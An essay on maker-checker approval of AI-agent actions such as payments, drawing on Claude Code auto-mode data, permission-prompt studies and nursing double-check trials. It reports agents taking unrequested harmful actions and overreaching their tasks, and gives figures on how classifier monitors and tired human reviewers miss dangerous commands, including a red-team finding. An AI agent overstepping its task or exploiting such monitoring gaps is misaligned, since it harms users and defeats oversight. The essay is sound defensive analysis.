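A strict rule can hold up a legitimate payment. If Alice requests it while Bob is on holiday and she is his deputy, she cannot approve it on his behalf, so the payment should normally wait until he returns.

Some payments can't wait, such as one that keeps the electricity on. The AuthZEN profile lets the enforcement point mark a request as an emergency, but this doesn't override the decision. McGuinness recommends that companies require a justification, make the approval as short-lived as practical, notify the responsible people and review the action afterwards. The profile doesn't specify who may approve in an emergency. If the company lets Alice approve the payment herself, it should record her as the sole approver, so that an auditor doesn't think two people checked it.

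It is better to name a third approver in advance, ideally somebody who doesn't use either agent, edit the schedules or report to Alice or Bob. A small company without such a person could ask its outside accountant to approve the few payments that neither Alice nor Bob can.

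## How often reviewers catch a bad action

Even if a system ensures that Bob, not Alice, approves the payment, Bob still has to notice when something is wrong with it. Some of the best recent data on how often people notice comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for several subscription plans. In this mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*).

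### What Anthropic measured

The figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) come from three samples that are easy to mix up:

| Sample | People | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts in ordinary use | Approved 97% | Not applicable |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, each shown to one paid tester | Caught 143 (13.6%) | Caught 937 (89%) |
| Real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged | Serious unrequested harm in 6.3% | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% |

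The approval rate was 93% in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The 97% rate doesn't prove that users review badly, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

The 13.6% figure is more informative, because every tester saw a command they should have refused. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what they were being tested on. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a "clearly dangerous" command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

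Anthropic doesn't define "clearly dangerous" any further or list the commands, so it's hard to judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

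The flagged sessions involved real work, but a model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have differed in more than how they handled approvals.

The testers were reviewing the agent they were using themselves, much as Alice would if she confirmed her own agent's payment, so none of these figures measures a second person's approval. Bob might catch more bad actions than they did, because he isn't trying to finish Alice's task and knows more about finance, or fewer, because he didn't see what she asked the agent to do.

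### Approval fatigue and poor prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop could come from differences between testers, if those who got through the most prompts also clicked fastest.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the prompts. User review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports about agents and files. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

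Fatigue can't fully explain the 13.6%, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Better information seems to help. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) when they saw a conventional prompt, but 29 of 120 (24.2%) when the display set out the consequences.

Most of that improvement came from the added facts rather than their arrangement. Participants who saw the same facts in a chronological log approved 39 of 120, and the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. The consequence display may also have made people slightly too cautious, as approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

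In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who answered requests as they came up approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond the agent's task. They refused about 60%, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so neither number is a general catch rate for human reviewers.

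Reviewers may also not know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks, and some of its output had defects that produced no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Bob's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether a payment needs another review.

### Do two nurses catch more errors than one?

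Hospitals have tested second-person checks more directly. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In an independent check, each nurse checks the details without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, such as the drug's name or dose, and the second may simply confirm it.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study by her team at a children's hospital in Australia. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses did one for only 36 (1%) and a primed check for 3,296 (93%).

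Among the doses that required a check, the team found 72 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 that were not. These rates are high because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The result is strong evidence against relying on primed checks, but it is almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few of them.

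*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors or harm. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which the second checker already knows the first's result.

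*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski and colleagues, 2024) compared single checks with independent double checks and found no difference in reported medication events, using data on 4,417 children over 40 months. However, staff can't report an error that nobody notices, so this measure could miss some of the benefit of double checks.

Simulations avoid that problem because researchers plant the errors and know how many there are. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked found the errors, compared with two of the 22 who single-checked.

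The best test of independent checks is a 2026 trial by Westbrook's team, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. They caught 66.3% of the planted errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks.

Only nurses with at least five years' experience clearly benefited from working in pairs. The share of errors they found rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. For less experienced nurses it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. Westbrook also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to find errors when they worked in pairs. This seems to describe the first checker's own performance, since pairs as a whole found more errors than nurses working alone.

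That drop matters for maker-checker too. If Alice knows that Bob will look at every large payment, she may check her agent's work less carefully.

### How much can a second reviewer add?

Suppose two people review the same action and either of them can block it. The share of bad actions they catch together is:

```
caught by either = p + (1 - p) × q
```

Here *p* is the first reviewer's catch rate, and *q* is the second reviewer's catch rate for the bad actions that the first one missed. If both reviewers catch 13.6% and their misses are fully independent, *q* is also 13.6%:

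```
0.136 + 0.864 × 0.136 = 0.254
```

Two reviewers together catch about 25.4% of bad actions. It would take about 15 independent reviewers with the same individual catch rate to match auto mode's 89%.

In practice *q* is usually lower than *p*. Some errors are hard for everyone to see, and the first reviewer has already caught many of the easy ones. A forged invoice or a summary from the agent can mislead both Alice and Bob if they both rely on it. Bob may also see that Alice has confirmed the payment and assume she checked the account number. If *q* falls to 5%, together they catch only 17.9% of bad actions.

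The nurses' trial gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would catch 88.6%. The pairs caught 77.7%, so they got about half the expected gain, even though the procedure required them to check separately.

People may also put in less effort when they share a job, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which participants watched an automated system for failures, alone or with others. Those who shared the job and didn't expect feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and even their combined result was no better. Those who shared the job and expected individual feedback did about as well individually as people who worked alone, and their combined result was better.

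A company can use this by giving Bob feedback on his decisions, for example after an auditor re-examines a sample of them. It can also have him look up the supplier's account number in the accounting system before he sees the agent's explanation or Alice's comments. He should look it up even if the bank signs the payment details, as in the OAuth transaction challenge.

The hospital studies are about mistakes, while maker-checker is also meant to prevent theft. A careless reviewer may still deter a thief. If Bob had a 13.6% chance of catching each fraudulent payment, and the chances were independent, he would have about a 77% chance of catching at least one of ten. The real chance is probably lower, because a reviewer who doesn't read the first request may not read the other nine. Still, evidence that double checks don't reduce medication errors isn't a good reason to let Alice pay invoices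 alone.

### Should companies keep approval for a few costly actions?

One response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She estimates that second checks in one children's hospital take about 300 nursing hours a day. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, defends the practice if hospitals use it selectively and do it properly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and also recommend concentrating double checks on higher-risk situations. They found that nurses skip checks when interrupted, short of time or unable to find a colleague, so a hospital that requires a second check also has to provide the staff for it.

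Some evidence supports Westbrook's proposal. In her team's observational study, nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it. They made 29 errors per 100 of those doses, compared with 37 per 100 when they checked alone. But nurses chose which doses to double-check, so the double-check itself may not explain the whole difference.

Maker-checker doesn't work if the first person decides whether a second approval is needed, because Alice could decide that her payment doesn't need Bob's approval. The company has to set the rule in advance, such as a €10,000 threshold.

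*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) includes a simulation in which each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next. The best approval policy depended on how quickly the simulated reviewers tired, which was assumed rather than measured. The more reliable lesson is that cutting prompts helps only if "the prompts that remain are the ones that matter".

A company can also reduce the number of requests with rules written in advance or with broad approvals like those in the AuthZEN profile, but people may allow too much. In the experiment on user-written policies, participants who wrote their own permission rules blocked less overreach than those who answered each request. The gap was 25 percentage points among the first 94 participants, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

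I think the case for fewer requests is good, but Anthropic's data suggests that reviewers would still miss most bad actions. Its testers caught only about 17% even before they had seen many prompts. A company that cuts Bob's requests from fifty a day to two should also have him use the time saved to check the invoice properly.

### Should an automated check come first?

An automated check can remove many bad requests before a person sees them. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks designed to find its weaknesses, the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it.

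The results suggest that a person would add little after such a check. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Together, people and auto mode caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Bob could add more to a payment check, because he may have information that the software lacks. A classifier might detect that an account number has changed, but Bob can call the supplier to ask why. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that no model can supply context missing from its input. They suggest combining automated filtering with human judgment on selected actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

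The company also has to decide what happens when the software and a person disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a person and an AI system judge a case independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. This saves the second person's time whenever the first two agree.

But a tiebreaker could be dangerous if the people are inattentive. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, the software would usually flag a dangerous command, but the first person would usually approve it, and so would the second. Together, the three would block only about 23% of dangerous commands, unless the disagreement made the second person look much more carefully. Letting either the software or the first person block a command would stop about 90%.

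For large payments, it is therefore safer to run the automated check first and send Bob only the payments that pass. A blocked payment should go back for correction or to someone who can investigate it. But automated checks also stop legitimate actions. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, AI models acting as approvers refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though the rate was about 2% without a flaw in the test material.

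Bob's screen also shouldn't display a green "safe" label before he decides. He already knows the payment passed the automated check, and the label could prime him, just as a nurse can prime a colleague by announcing the dose before asking them to check it.
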